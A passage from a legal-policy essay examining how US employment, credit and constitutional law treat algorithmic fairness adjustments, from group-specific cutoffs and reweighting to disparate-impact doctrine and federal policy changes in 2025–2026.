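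Kim argues that many of these changes need no such defence, because they are not discrimination. Kim's supporting cases include *Duffy v. Wolle*, in which a man complained that an employer had advertised a post nationally to attract a diverse pool of applicants, and then hired a woman. The court held that having to compete with more qualified people is not a harm the law recognises. In Kim's view, race or sex may motivate an employer to change its procedures, provided that it does not then decide about individuals on either basis.

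Disparate treatment can also be hard to prove. An applicant must link the protected attribute to the decision, for example by showing that the decision would have been different without the attribute. Kim points out that developers make many choices in building a model, and that a different random sample of training data can change who gets selected. An applicant can't easily show that they would have got the job if the developer had ignored race, because there is no single correct model to compare against. Kim accepts that some methods are probably illegal and that the legality of others is unclear, especially when the model uses race to score new applicants.

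The legal changes since 2025 weaken Bent's position more than Kim's. If the Supreme Court overturned *Weber*, Bent would lose one of the main defences, whereas Kim's argument does not depend on affirmative action law. Kim's argument is weakest against Title VII's other test of causation, under which an employer breaks the law if race was "a motivating factor" for any employment practice, even if other factors also motivated it. A displaced applicant could argue that adopting a model is an employment practice and that race motivated the choice. Kim can answer with *Ricci*'s approval of fair test design and with *Hayden*, but no court has tested the argument on a predictive model.

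### Different cutoffs for each group

Group-specific thresholds are the clearest violation because they match the wording of section 703(l). Re-ranking or using percentiles within each group repeats what the Employment Service did. Neither *Weber* nor better accuracy is a reliable defence. Under Title VII, business necessity cannot excuse intentional discrimination, so the organisation could not argue that it needed the two cutoffs to find good staff.

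Increasing the number of places to 500 would not solve the problem. This would displace nobody, but the employer would still select all of B's middle scorers and none of the 200 in A, any of whom could object to the different cutoffs.

The organisation's best argument would be that its score is not a test, because an applicant sits an exam, whereas a model may only analyse a CV and existing records. But the score ranks people by predicted performance, as the old aptitude test did, and a court could easily treat the two alike. Even if section 703(l) did not apply, separate cutoffs would still be disparate treatment and would need a defence. To defend them with a plan modelled on *Weber*, the organisation would have to show that B was shut out of these jobs in the past and set an end point for the plan. It could at least argue that A still gets 360 of the 440 places under equal opportunity.

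### Changing the training data

Reweighting the data is much easier to defend. The developer changes how much each past case counts before the model scores anyone, and the finished model applies one rule to all applicants. In the invented example, reweighting changes nobody's result, so nobody has a loss to sue over. Where reweighting changes who gets a job, the employer can cite *Ricci* on test design and *Hayden* on scoring everyone the same way.

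Kim's argument is strongest when the new weights correct a known fault, such as a sample with too few women. It is weaker for the standard method, which sets the weights so that success is unrelated to group in the weighted data, whether or not the records are wrong. An applicant could argue that this is an indirect form of racial balancing. Relabelling is riskier still, because the developer changes some people's recorded successes to failures on the basis of their membership in A. Section 703(l) probably doesn't cover these changes, since it concerns the results of tests used to select applicants rather than old performance records, but no court has interpreted it in such a case.

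### Training with the attribute and scoring without it

The two readings of the law conflict most directly when a model's training takes race into account but its scoring of applicants does not. An employer can argue that two applicants with identical files get the same score, so it has treated nobody differently because of race. *Hayden* supports this argument.

Justice Scalia made the opposite argument in his *Ricci* concurrence, which no other justice joined. He wrote that a private employer would surely be guilty of discrimination if it avoided a racial quota but intentionally designed its hiring practices to achieve the same result. That description reasonably fits a fairness constraint that equalises selection rates. A model trained under such a constraint can favour a group through proxies, as the simulated hiring model did with long hair.

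Proof is also easier here than Kim's general argument suggests. The penalty for unequal selection rates is a term in the code, so an expert witness could set it to zero and retrain the model on the same data with the same random settings. Comparing the two models would identify the displaced applicants, like the 43 students in the admissions experiment. This would give those applicants the baseline that Kim says is usually missing, though it would not prove that the penalty is illegal.

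### Choosing among equally accurate models

Choosing the model with the smallest gap is probably the safest method, because an employer that refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative can be liable for disparate impact. Kim's point about baselines also applies fully, because an applicant selected by only one of several equally good models has little claim that the employer had to use that model.

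The employer should finish searching for a fairer model before anyone applies. If it scores its applicants, sees that too few from B would be selected, and then switches models, that looks like what New Haven did. It should also be able to show that the models are equally good. It might struggle to call the new model an equally valid alternative if it accepted a loss of 1 or 2% in performance, as lenders who search for fairer models often do.

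The search cannot help the invented organisation, which has only the three score bands, but an employer with richer data might find an equally accurate model with a smaller racial gap. Kim and Scalia would disagree about whether choosing that model for its smaller gap is a decision made "because of" race, and no court has decided the question for a predictive model.

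## What does the US Constitution allow a public body to do?

Title VII binds private and public employers. A state university, court or welfare agency that scores people with a model must also obey the Fourteenth Amendment, which bars states from denying anyone "the equal protection of the laws". Anderson (2024) explains in *Race-Conscious Admissions and Equal Protection in Higher Education* that the same standard binds the federal government, and that Title VI of the Civil Rights Act extends it to private universities that take federal money.

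How strictly a court reviews a public body's decisions depends on how that body sorts people. An agency that sorts by income or neighbourhood needs only a rational reason. One that sorts by sex must show that doing so is substantially related to an important aim. One that sorts by race faces strict scrutiny, which means it must prove that its use of race is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

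In *Adarand Constructors v. Peña* (1995), the Supreme Court held that strict scrutiny applies to every racial classification by government, including those meant to help a minority. The case concerned extra payments to federal highway contractors who hired disadvantaged subcontractors, a category presumed to include racial minorities. Ho and Xiang read the decision as less restrictive than it sounds, because the Court required strict scrutiny in order to tell helpful classifications from harmful ones.

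A public body that uses race to set group-specific thresholds, re-rank a list or even just break ties will therefore face strict scrutiny. Seattle's school district used race as a tiebreaker for oversubscribed high schools whose racial balance differed from the district's by more than ten percentage points, favouring white or non-white students depending on the school. The Supreme Court struck the system down in *Parents Involved* (2007).

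### Fixed points and individual review

University admissions were an exception for 45 years. In *Bakke* (1978), Justice Lewis Powell rejected the medical school's argument that it could reserve places to counter discrimination in society, but accepted that the educational benefits of a diverse student body were a compelling interest.

The Supreme Court applied that idea to the University of Michigan's two admissions systems in 2003. In *Gratz v. Bollinger* it struck down the undergraduate system because of its automatic 20-point bonus, a fifth of the points that guaranteed admission. In *Grutter v. Bollinger* it upheld the law school's individual review, which gave race no fixed weight. *Grutter* also required a university to seriously consider race-neutral alternatives, avoid quotas and undue harm to other groups, and eventually end its racial preferences, which the Court expected to be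 unnecessary in 25 years.

A model that uses race falls on the *Gratz* side of this line because it gives race a numerical weight. Ho and Xiang reject the defence that race would be only one of a model's many inputs, because Michigan's points system also counted grades, test scores, essays and much else. Adding a human reviewer would help only if the reviewer changed the results by an unquantified amount.

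Ho and Xiang conclude that the admissions cases are incoherent. Narrow tailoring requires a preference to be no larger than necessary, but a court can't check this if the university isn't allowed to state the preference's size. The criticism is sound, even if individual review has other advantages.

### The Harvard ruling and a fairness constraint

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), six justices held that the admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina were unlawful. They did not formally overrule *Grutter*, although Justice Thomas wrote that they had done so in effect. One question is whether their reasons also apply to a fairness constraint, which limits the gap between groups' selection rates while a model is being trained.

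In *Harvard*, the majority objected that a court could not measure the universities' aims, such as preparing future leaders. A fairness constraint is easier to measure, because the developer sets the largest acceptable gap between groups and anyone can check the result. But it measures racial balance, and the Supreme Court has long held that a university may not seek a specified percentage of a racial group for its own sake. In *Harvard*, the Court treated steady minority shares from year to year as a sign of such balancing. Demographic parity is therefore the requirement most open to legal challenge, because it is so easy to measure. Equal opportunity is easier to defend because it does not fix any group's share of places, but it still needs a compelling interest to justify it.

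The Court also found the racial categories arbitrary. "Asian" grouped together students from very different backgrounds, and Middle Eastern students had no clear place. A constraint uses whatever categories are in the data. Agencies that estimate race from surnames and addresses would have an even harder time defending their categories. If an agency has evidence that its records are wrong for a particular group, it could at least define the group by that evidence.

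The Court also objected that the universities used race against some applicants. Places are limited, so favouring one applicant disadvantages another. According to JD Supra, the Court noted that Harvard's use of race had reduced the number of Asian Americans it admitted by 11%. The reductions in the invented example are similar, as equal opportunity cuts A's places by 10% and demographic parity cuts them by 12%.

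The majority held that the programmes relied on stereotypes because they assumed that students of one race think alike. A constraint makes no assumption about anyone's opinions, but a lower cutoff for everyone in B does assume that the records understate each member's chances. That assumption is reasonable if the errors are spread evenly, but not if they affected only people who worked for certain supervisors.

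Finally, neither university could say when it would stop considering race. A constraint that equalises selection rates stops having any effect once the unadjusted model selects both groups at the same rate. That would probably not satisfy the Court, which refused to accept a promise to stop when stereotypes had broken down. A developer would do better to tie the adjustment to the faulty records and end it when accurate records replace them.

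### Preferences based on documented discrimination

Ho and Xiang argued in 2020 that the legal basis for algorithmic fairness should come from government contracting cases rather than university admissions cases. The leading contracting case is *City of Richmond v. J.A. Croson Co.* (1989). Richmond, Virginia, required its main contractors to subcontract at least 30% of each contract's value to minority-owned firms. The Supreme Court struck the rule down because the city had no adequate evidence of discrimination in its construction industry. But the Court said that a city could act against discrimination it had identified, even if the city had only been a "passive participant" in discrimination by private firms.

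Governments have since used explicit numbers in contracting. Some set targets, such as giving 5% of contracts to minority-owned firms. Others adjust bids when comparing them. If an agency adds 10% to other firms' bids, a bid of $100,000 counts as $110,000, and a minority-owned firm can win at $105,000. To justify either measure, the agency usually commissions a disparity study, which compares minority-owned firms' share of contracts with their share of the firms qualified to do the work.

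This suits models better, because a court can accept a numerical adjustment if the evidence supports its size. Ho and Xiang suggest that the university in *Gratz* might have justified its 20-point bonus for minority applicants by showing that its preference for the children of alumni had put them at an average disadvantage of 20 points.

The precedents offer less support than this suggests. The Supreme Court struck down the preference in *Croson* and sent the one in *Adarand* back to the lower courts without approving it. A federal appeals court later struck down a price adjustment at the Defense Department because the disparity studies behind it were too weak. Ho and Xiang acknowledge that governments often fail to produce good enough evidence, and that an agency that buys a model trained on a company's data may struggle to show that it is responsible for the bias.

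The scope for such preferences has narrowed since Ho and Xiang wrote. In *Harvard*, the majority said that the Court had recognised only two compelling interests outside university admissions: preventing serious danger in prisons, such as a race riot, and remedying specific past discrimination that violated the Constitution or a statute. Preferring the children of alumni is generally legal, so Ho and Xiang's argument for the 20 points would probably fail.

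In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Supreme Court set out the conditions for remedying discrimination. Louisiana had six congressional districts, one with a Black majority. A federal judge held that the Voting Rights Act probably required a second, so the state drew one. Other voters sued, and the Court held by six votes to three that the new map was unconstitutional because the Act had not required it. The majority accepted that complying with the Act, correctly interpreted, can be a compelling interest. But a government that wants to remedy past discrimination must identify the specific instances, determine the "precise scope of the injury" and have a strong basis in evidence that the remedy is necessary. Discrimination in society, or in an industry or region as a whole, is not enough to justify a remedy.

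An agency could still meet these conditions if it found that its own supervisors had illegally marked down Black employees and could measure by how much. It could argue for lowering the cutoff for Black employees only as far as needed to hold both groups to the same real standard. But narrow tailoring also requires the agency to consider race-neutral remedies, and good evidence of the error often makes one available. An agency that knows which ratings are wrong can correct them, or it can stop using the ratings, as Kim's employer did. The argument for a separate cutoff is strongest when an audit of a sample shows how often the records are wrong but not which records outside the sample are wrong.

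*Callais* also makes it riskier to adjust a model out of fear of a lawsuit. Louisiana drew a new map because a judge had told it that its old one was probably illegal. The Supreme Court called this understandable but still struck down the new map.

### Accuracy as a defence

A public body might use a protected attribute solely to improve its predictions. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, Eric Loomis objected to a Wisconsin judge's use of a COMPAS risk score at sentencing, partly because the software scores men and women differently. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed this as a way to make the scores more accurate. Women reoffend less often than men, so a single scale would overestimate women's risk.

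*Loomis* is weak authority for adjusting models because Loomis argued only that his sentencing had violated due process, the right to a fair procedure. According to Ho and Xiang, the court suggested that it might have reached a different result if he had brought an equal protection claim.

In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state pointed out that police had arrested 2% of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving, compared with 0.18% of women that age, but the Court held that this difference did not justify the law. A risk score that uses sex is easier to defend because it also considers each defendant's own record, but *Craig* shows that a real difference between the sexes may not be enough to justify treating them differently.

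The defence is much weaker for race, because the Supreme Court has not recognised better prediction as a compelling interest. The defence may also lack a factual basis, since Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that adding race did not improve their predictions of violent crime in Broward County.

Ho and Xiang warn that the recorded outcomes may themselves be biased, a problem known as label bias. If courts have been more lenient with women than with men who committed the same acts, women will have fewer recorded reconvictions. A separate scale for women would then build that leniency into the scores, while a single scale for both sexes might partly correct it.

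### Neutral rules chosen for their racial effects

A public body can avoid classifying anyone by race and still choose its rule with racial results in mind. It might change the outcome that a model predicts, pick the model with the smallest gap between racial groups from several equally accurate ones, or train a model with a fairness penalty and leave race out of its inputs. The hardest constitutional question about these methods is whether strict scrutiny applies to such a choice.

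The test of purpose comes from the Supreme Court's *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts considered qualified veterans for state jobs ahead of everyone else. Helen Feeney, who was not a veteran, passed several exams but ranked below male veterans with lower scores. Nearly all veterans were men, and the legislature knew it. The Court still upheld the law, reasoning that a government can know a rule will harm a group without intending the harm. A challenger must show that the government chose the rule at least partly "because of", and not merely "in spite of", its adverse effects on the group.

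The leading application to admissions is the Fourth Circuit's *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023). Thomas Jefferson High School in Virginia, one of the best public schools in the country, used to select students largely by standardised tests. In 2020 the school board dropped the tests and guaranteed each middle school in the area places for 1.5% of its eighth-grade students. The new policy counted grades, essays and factors such as family poverty. Assessors did not see applicants' names or race. Board members had complained openly about how few Black and Hispanic students the school admitted.

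| Group | Share of offers, 2020 | Share of offers, 2021 | Share of applicants, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian American | about 73% | 54.4% | 48.6% |
| White | 17.7% | 22.4% | 23.9% |
| Hispanic | 3.3% | 11.3% | 11.0% |
| Black | under 3% | 7.9% | 10.0% |

A group that included Asian American parents sued and won in the trial court, but the Fourth Circuit reversed by two votes to one. It held that a challenger to a neutral rule must prove both that the rule bears more heavily on one race and that the government intended this. The court compared the groups' success under the new policy and found no disparate impact on Asian American applicants, because they still did best. The majority thought a comparison with earlier years would turn the old results into a permanent quota.

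The Supreme Court declined to review the case in February 2024. In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board*, Alito (2024) dissented, joined by Justice Thomas. Offers to Asian Americans had fallen by 56 even though the class had grown by 64. Justice Alito imagined a high school where 15% of the students are Black, as are ten of the twelve basketball players. On the principal's orders, the coach uses a neutral pretext to replace five of the Black players with white players. Justice Alito argued that the Fourth Circuit would find no disparate impact, because Black students would still have 42% of the places on the team.

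The two measures also give different answers in the invented example. Suppose a neutral model produced the same selections as demographic parity. Both groups would have a selection rate of 44%, so nobody in A could show a disparate impact under the Fourth Circuit's test. In Justice Alito's view, the model would burden A, because A's rate would have fallen from 50% while B's rose from 20%. Dorf on Law's *Justice Alito's Hypocritical and Question-Begging Dissent in the Fairfax County Magnet School* (2024) argues that the dissent assumes what it needs to prove. The argument has some force, because a before-and-after comparison treats the old rule as the correct baseline, even if that rule relied on faulty records. But the basketball example exposes a weakness in the Fourth Circuit's test. If the government's purpose is to remove people because of their race, it should not matter that their group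 still does well.

Justice Alito did not address intent, the Fourth Circuit's other ground for its decision. The Fourth Circuit majority said that wanting more Black and Hispanic students is not the same as wanting fewer Asian American students, even though places are limited. It pointed out that the Supreme Court had repeatedly declined to treat race-neutral efforts to increase diversity as suspect.

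Virginia (2023), joined by 20 other states, argued in a brief to the Supreme Court that the Fourth Circuit had ruled without the guidance of *Harvard*, which was decided a month later. The majority in *Harvard* warned that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". But it said that universities could consider what applicants wrote about how race had affected their lives, so it did not forbid every policy that might help minority applicants.

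Feeney's distinction between acting "because of" a group's losses and acting "in spite of" them matters for how developers write a fairness penalty. The usual penalty, *λ*|*q*_A − *q*_B|, shrinks when a model raises B's selection rate or lowers A's. A displaced applicant could therefore argue that the agency directly sought A's losses. If the penalty applied only when B's rate fell below a minimum, A's losses would follow from the shortage of places, and the agency could more plausibly say that it acted in spite of them. No court has ruled on either version.

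*Callais* strengthens the case against penalties that aim at a racial target. Louisiana's voting map didn't name anyone's race, but the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to it because the state's "underlying goal was racial". The state had drawn the new district so that more than half its voting-age population would be Black. A model trained until its selection rates match across racial groups is more like that map than like the Fairfax policy, which had no racial target and explicitly ruled out seeking one.

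Other parts of *Callais* favour the school board. The majority held that a state violates the Voting Rights Act only if the evidence strongly suggests intentional discrimination, and that challengers must separate race from the state's legitimate aims. If courts require the same of applicants who challenge a neutral admissions policy, those applicants will have to separate race from aims such as admitting poorer students and those from neglected schools. The Justice Department has since relied on *Callais* to argue for a narrower reading of disparate impact.

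The majority also discussed maps drawn by algorithm, the closest comparison to a search among equally accurate models. If a program that used only lawful criteria produced many maps with a majority-Black district, and the state rejected them all without a legitimate reason, a court could infer a racial motive. Maps that the challengers drew using race would not support that inference. By analogy, a public body has a stronger legal position if it trains its candidate models without race than if it trains them with a fairness penalty. It would still use race to compare the finished models, and the Supreme Court did not say whether a state may choose one of the race-blind maps because of its racial effects.

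## Can US law demand fewer disparities and still forbid the adjustment?

If an American employer uses the invented organisation's single cutoff, it selects 50% of group A's applicants and 20% of group B's, and someone in B can sue over the difference. If it lowers B's cutoff to close the gap, it breaks section 703(l), the 1991 ban on adjusting test scores by group, and the people it displaces can sue. It can obey both rules only if it has a way to reduce the disparity without sorting people by race or sex. Federal officials now argue that the duty to justify disparities pushes employers to adopt the preferences the law forbids. In 2026 they withdrew much of their support for that duty in employment and credit, and went to court against a state that had extended it to AI.

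### A disparate-impact claim in three steps

The Supreme Court first recognised disparate-impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). A power company in North Carolina required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for its better jobs. These requirements kept out far more Black than white workers, and neither had much to do with how well people did the work. Although the lower courts had found that the company did not intend to discriminate, the Supreme Court ruled against the company, reasoning that Congress had aimed Title VII at the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them.

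In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Court made such claims harder to win, partly by requiring workers to persuade the judge that a practice had no business justification. Congress reversed that part in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 and wrote the claim into Title VII. The ban on score adjustment is in the same act, so Congress evidently thought that employers could comply with both. A claim now has three steps:

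1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer then has to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

For the first step, people often use the four-fifths rule of thumb from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978.

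| Rule | Share of A taken | Share of B taken | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers only | 50% | 20% | 0.40 |
| Equal opportunity | 45% | 40% | 0.89 |
| Demographic parity | 44% | 44% | 1.00 |

Both adjusted rules clear the four-fifths threshold. The unadjusted rule falls far below it, and with 1,000 applicants the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. This does not yet mean the employer has broken the law, but it does have to justify the cutoff.

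High scorers succeed more often, which is good evidence that the score is job-related if the records are accurate. But if "success" means a good rating from a supervisor, and supervisors rated B's members unfairly low, then the score partly predicts the supervisors' bias. Showing that high scorers get high ratings would then prove little. The threat of a claim therefore gives employers a reason to check their records before anyone sues.

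At the third step, the worker can't propose a lower cutoff for B, because adopting it would be illegal. The worker could legally propose a lottery among all 700 high and middle scorers, whatever their group. B would get about 63 places and A about 377, which raises the ratio from 0.40 to 0.67. But the organisation would lose about 25 expected successes, four times as many as under equal opportunity, because the lottery replaces high scorers with middle scorers in both groups. An employer could fairly answer that the lottery serves its purpose less well. The law therefore probably doesn't require the lottery, even though it forbids the way of narrowing the gap that would lose the fewest expected successes.

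When an employer has more detailed data, a worker's more promising option is to propose another model that is as accurate but has a smaller gap between groups. The worker's expert could retrain models on the same data and show the court what the employer could have used.

The Supreme Court extended this kind of claim to housing in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A non-profit group complained that Texas gave too many tax credits for low-income housing in Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, but with limits. A claimant must show that a policy caused the disparity, and defendants must be allowed to explain the valid interests behind their policies. The Court warned that without such limits, defendants might adopt racial quotas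 to avoid being sued.

### Does the duty push employers into preferences?

Justice Scalia wrote in *Ricci* that the disparate-impact rules "place a racial thumb on the scales". Heriot (2020) extends this criticism in *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal*, arguing that it is hard to think of a real job qualification that doesn't have a disparate impact on some racial, religious, national or sex group, so an employer may have to defend nearly anything it does.

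Defending a practice is also expensive. The Uniform Guidelines call for a validation study and list between 19 and 34 "essential" items for its documentation alone, depending on the type of study. An employer might find it easier to adjust its selections so that the disparity is too small to need defending.

The invented organisation can calculate that giving places to 34 of B's middle scorers instead of 34 of A's high scorers would raise the ratio to 0.81 and lose 5.1 expected successes. That would probably cost less than a validation study followed by a lawsuit. Using a separate cutoff for each group would be illegal and hard to hide, but a fairness constraint in the training code could have a similar effect without anyone outside the organisation noticing.

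The incentive is therefore real, but it isn't the only one. The same employer risks a claim from the people it displaces, and the Supreme Court's ruling in *Ames* has made such claims easier to bring. It can also avoid liability by showing that its score works, or by correcting its records if the score doesn't. Critics of disparate impact rely mainly on legal reasoning and on New Haven's decision to discard its exam results, neither of which shows how many employers have chosen a quiet quota over these options.

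### The Justice Department's opinion

EEOC chair Andrea Lucas asked the Justice Department in February 2026 whether the EEOC's reading of the disparate-impact provisions was constitutional. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, replied on 9 June that it was not. Its opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), is the fullest official statement of the case against the doctrine.

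1. The Constitution guarantees equal treatment and has never guaranteed equal outcomes, so a neutral law is not unconstitutional just because it burdens one race more.
2. Disparate-impact liability, as the EEOC has applied it, pressures employers to look at the racial results of their policies and change them because of race.
3. The government may not make private employers do what the Constitution forbids it to do itself.
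4. Where a statute's wording allows, lawyers should read it in a way that avoids breaking the Constitution. Title VII should therefore reach only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

The fourth step follows *Callais*, in which the Supreme Court narrowed the Voting Rights Act in much the same way. The Office also quotes a June 2026 order in *Allen v. Milligan* about a "tension" with "our colorblind Constitution". That order concerned voting, not employment, and the Office inserted "disparate-impact" and "Title VII" into the quotation in square brackets.

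*Griggs* is an obstacle to this reading, because the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Office answers that the risk of intent was serious, since Duke Power had rigidly segregated its jobs and introduced the new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. Those facts count against Duke Power, but the Court said that good intentions would not have saved the company, and the Office's reading leaves that statement with very little effect.

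The Office then sets three limits on liability.

Business necessity becomes easy to prove. An employer need only show that a practice is a rational or helpful way of serving a valid purpose, and the Office presumes that aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and similar requirements are job-related. The invented organisation would pass easily, and probably even if supervisors had marked down B's members, because a score that predicts supervisors' ratings has a plausible connection with the job. This is the most important change for biased data because it removes much of the legal pressure on employers to check whether their records are accurate.

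The worker must also prove that the challenged practice caused the disparity, and must allege facts supporting this from the start of the case. The Office excludes disparities that come from external factors. In the invented example, a cutoff produces the gap in hiring, while unequal schooling may produce the gap in scores. If a court treated the schooling as the cause, workers could rarely win where the gap in ability is real.

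Finally, the worker must identify an alternative that has less disparate impact and is equally effective, taking cost into account. If the two sides can reasonably disagree about cost or effectiveness, the employer wins. This standard could not require an employer to accept a model that is 1 or 2% worse in exchange for a smaller gap, as some lenders do.

These limits fit the 1991 Act badly. The Act requires the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job-related, but a presumption in the employer's favour relieves it of much of that burden. The Office also relies on *Wards Cove* for its point about the cost of alternatives, but Congress instructed courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the Supreme Court decided that case.

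The Office's position is also awkward for an employer that searches for a fairer model. If the search finds one that costs nothing and performs as well, the Office would treat refusing it as evidence of intentional discrimination. Yet the Office also holds that a neutral step taken to change the racial balance is intentional discrimination against the group that loses places. The employer would therefore have to adopt the model without aiming to change the racial balance, even though that change makes the model preferable.

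In the second half of the opinion, the Office calls the EEOC's guidelines on voluntary affirmative action unconstitutional because they encouraged preferences without proof that anyone had broken the law. It does not say that *Weber* is no longer good law, but it lists reasons why "some might argue" that. It concludes that employers may base decisions on race, at most, to remedy specific instances of past discrimination.

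### The replies, and whom the opinion binds

A group of former EEOC officials, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal on 1 July. As Husch Blackwell summarises it, they argue that Title VII has never been limited to bad motives, because since 1964 it has forbidden practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They say that the *Ricci* majority already reconciled disparate impact with the ban on disparate treatment, and that the Office relies instead on Justice Scalia's solo concurrence. They also think *Callais* has little bearing, since Louisiana had deliberately drawn a district by race.

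The former officials worry that employers will use AI screening tools without checking them against the requirements of the job. Disparate-impact law is one of the few rules that make employers examine whether automated systems create unjustified barriers. The worry seems reasonable. Developers who train models on faulty records usually have no bad motive, so a rule limited to likely intent would miss the most common way these models do harm.

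Pauline Kim, who wrote the defence of race-aware models discussed earlier, replied in November with Olatunde Johnson of Columbia Law School. In their abstract, reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), they accuse the Office of inventing a conflict with the Equal Protection Clause. They argue that Title VII does not require racial proportionality, and that the Office offers no evidence that disparate impact doctrine forces employers to discriminate. They add that Congress had the power to pass the rule under the Commerce Clause as well as the Fourteenth Amendment.

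The three-step structure supports the critics on proportionality. With a ratio of 0.40, the invented organisation must defend its score, but if the score is good and no equivalent exists, the ratio can stay at 0.40. The critics also have the better reading of the statute. The constitutional question is more open than they allow, because the Court in *Ricci* expressly declined to decide whether a fear of disparate-impact liability could ever justify discriminatory treatment under the Constitution. After *Callais*, the opinion may be more accurate as a prediction of what the Supreme Court will do than as an account of what Congress wrote.

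For now, the opinion is neither a court ruling nor a change in the statute. Kim and Johnson say that such opinions are not binding outside the executive branch and deserve no special weight there. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says more narrowly that this one binds only the EEOC, which asked for it. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* reports that lawyers and labour economists advise employers to keep monitoring their selection tools, since the opinion can't protect them from private suits or state enforcement.

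### Colorado's AI law

The same argument arose over AI with a 2024 Colorado law, SB 24-205. The law required companies that develop or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring, lending and housing, to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". It defined this to include unlawful differential impact as well as unlawful differential treatment. It exempted the use of AI to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination.

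In *xAI v. Weiser*, Elon Musk's AI company sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, to block the law, mainly on free-speech grounds. The Justice Department joined the case against Colorado under the Equal Protection Clause. It argued that holding companies responsible for unequal results pushed them to treat people differently by race and sex, and that the exemption permitted discrimination as long as the aim was diversity or redress.

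The claim about unequal results is the Office of Legal Counsel's argument applied to a state, and it has the same weakness. A company could have met a duty of reasonable care without setting a second cutoff, by testing its model, repairing its data or choosing among equally accurate models. President Trump had complained in a December 2025 executive order that the Colorado law might force AI models to "produce false results". That could happen if a company changed accurate predictions to even out the numbers. But if a model's records missed one in five of group B's successes, its results would be false without the adjustment.

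The claim about the exemption doesn't depend on a theory about incentives, because the exemption openly favours one kind of purpose. But the exemption had less practical reach than claimed. It exempted certain conduct only from the AI law, so an employer that relied on it to lower B's cutoff would still have broken section 703(l). Widening a pool of applicants is also closer to recruitment than to a preference in the final decision.

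Colorado's legislature has since replaced the law with SB 26-189, which takes effect in January 2027 and focuses on notifying people of automated decisions that affect them. Courts therefore have less reason to decide whether the 2024 duty was constitutional, but the question may arise again under another state's law.

### Credit

Credit law used to expressly allow what section 703(l) forbids employers to do. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex and other characteristics, but it also permits special purpose credit programmes for people whom lenders have underserved. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sets the detailed rules in Regulation B. Under the old version, a for-profit lender could define the group by race or sex if it had a written plan and grounds for thinking that these people would otherwise probably be refused credit or get it on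 worse terms. A lender in the invented organisation's position could have used such a programme to lend to B's middle scorers.

A new version of Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026 and restricts these programmes. The text the Bureau proposed in November 2025 barred for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. The Act directly protects non-profit programmes for economically disadvantaged people but leaves the standards for commercial programmes to the Bureau, so the Bureau has most power over banks. A comparison by So and D'Ignazio of programmes that select by race with other kinds gives some idea of what a race-blind replacement might lose.

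The same rule removes disparate impact from Regulation B. The Act itself has no equivalent of the three steps that Congress added to Title VII in 1991. Lenders tested their models for disparate impact, and many searched for less discriminatory ones, largely because the regulation and its official commentary recognised such claims. They now have less reason to do either. Borrowers can still argue that the Act's own words create disparate-impact liability, and since *Loper Bright* (2024) judges don't have to defer to an agency's interpretation. But the argument is harder to make than in employment. Mortgage borrowers are in a stronger position, because the Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages and *Inclusive Communities* still stands.

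Lenders may therefore have to give up both open preferences for a disadvantaged group and the search for an equally accurate model with smaller disparities. Restricting preferences might at least protect some people from loans they can't repay. That reason doesn't apply to the search, which needn't involve lending to people who are less likely to repay.

### What federal agencies have withdrawn

Most of the other changes carry out Executive Order 14281 of 23 April 2025, which directed agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability.

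- On 10 December 2025, the Justice Department published a rule removing disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, which governs organisations that receive federal money.
- On 4 June 2026, the EEOC issued an enforcement plan that put intentional discrimination ahead of disparate impact. According to the National Law Review, it had already stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims.
- On 6 July 2026, the end of the EEOC's affirmative action guidelines took effect, as Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) explains.
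- In July 2026, the government's own personnel office, OPM, removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from the regulations on federal hiring, citing the Office of Legal Counsel.
- On 21 July 2026, the EEOC voted by two to one to propose ending the yearly reports in which larger employers count their staff by race and sex.
- In October 2026, the EEOC's plan to rescind the Uniform Guidelines themselves went to the White House for review, as reported in Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.
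- On 28 October 2026, the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, with immediate effect.

Since 1966, employers with at least 100 workers have filed demographic reports on their staff, which let the EEOC and the public see who holds which jobs. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) quotes the agency's argument that the requirement may promote discrimination rather than reduce it. That argument treats gathering the data as a step towards preferential treatment. But an employer that stops collecting the data can't tell whether faulty records are skewing its model.

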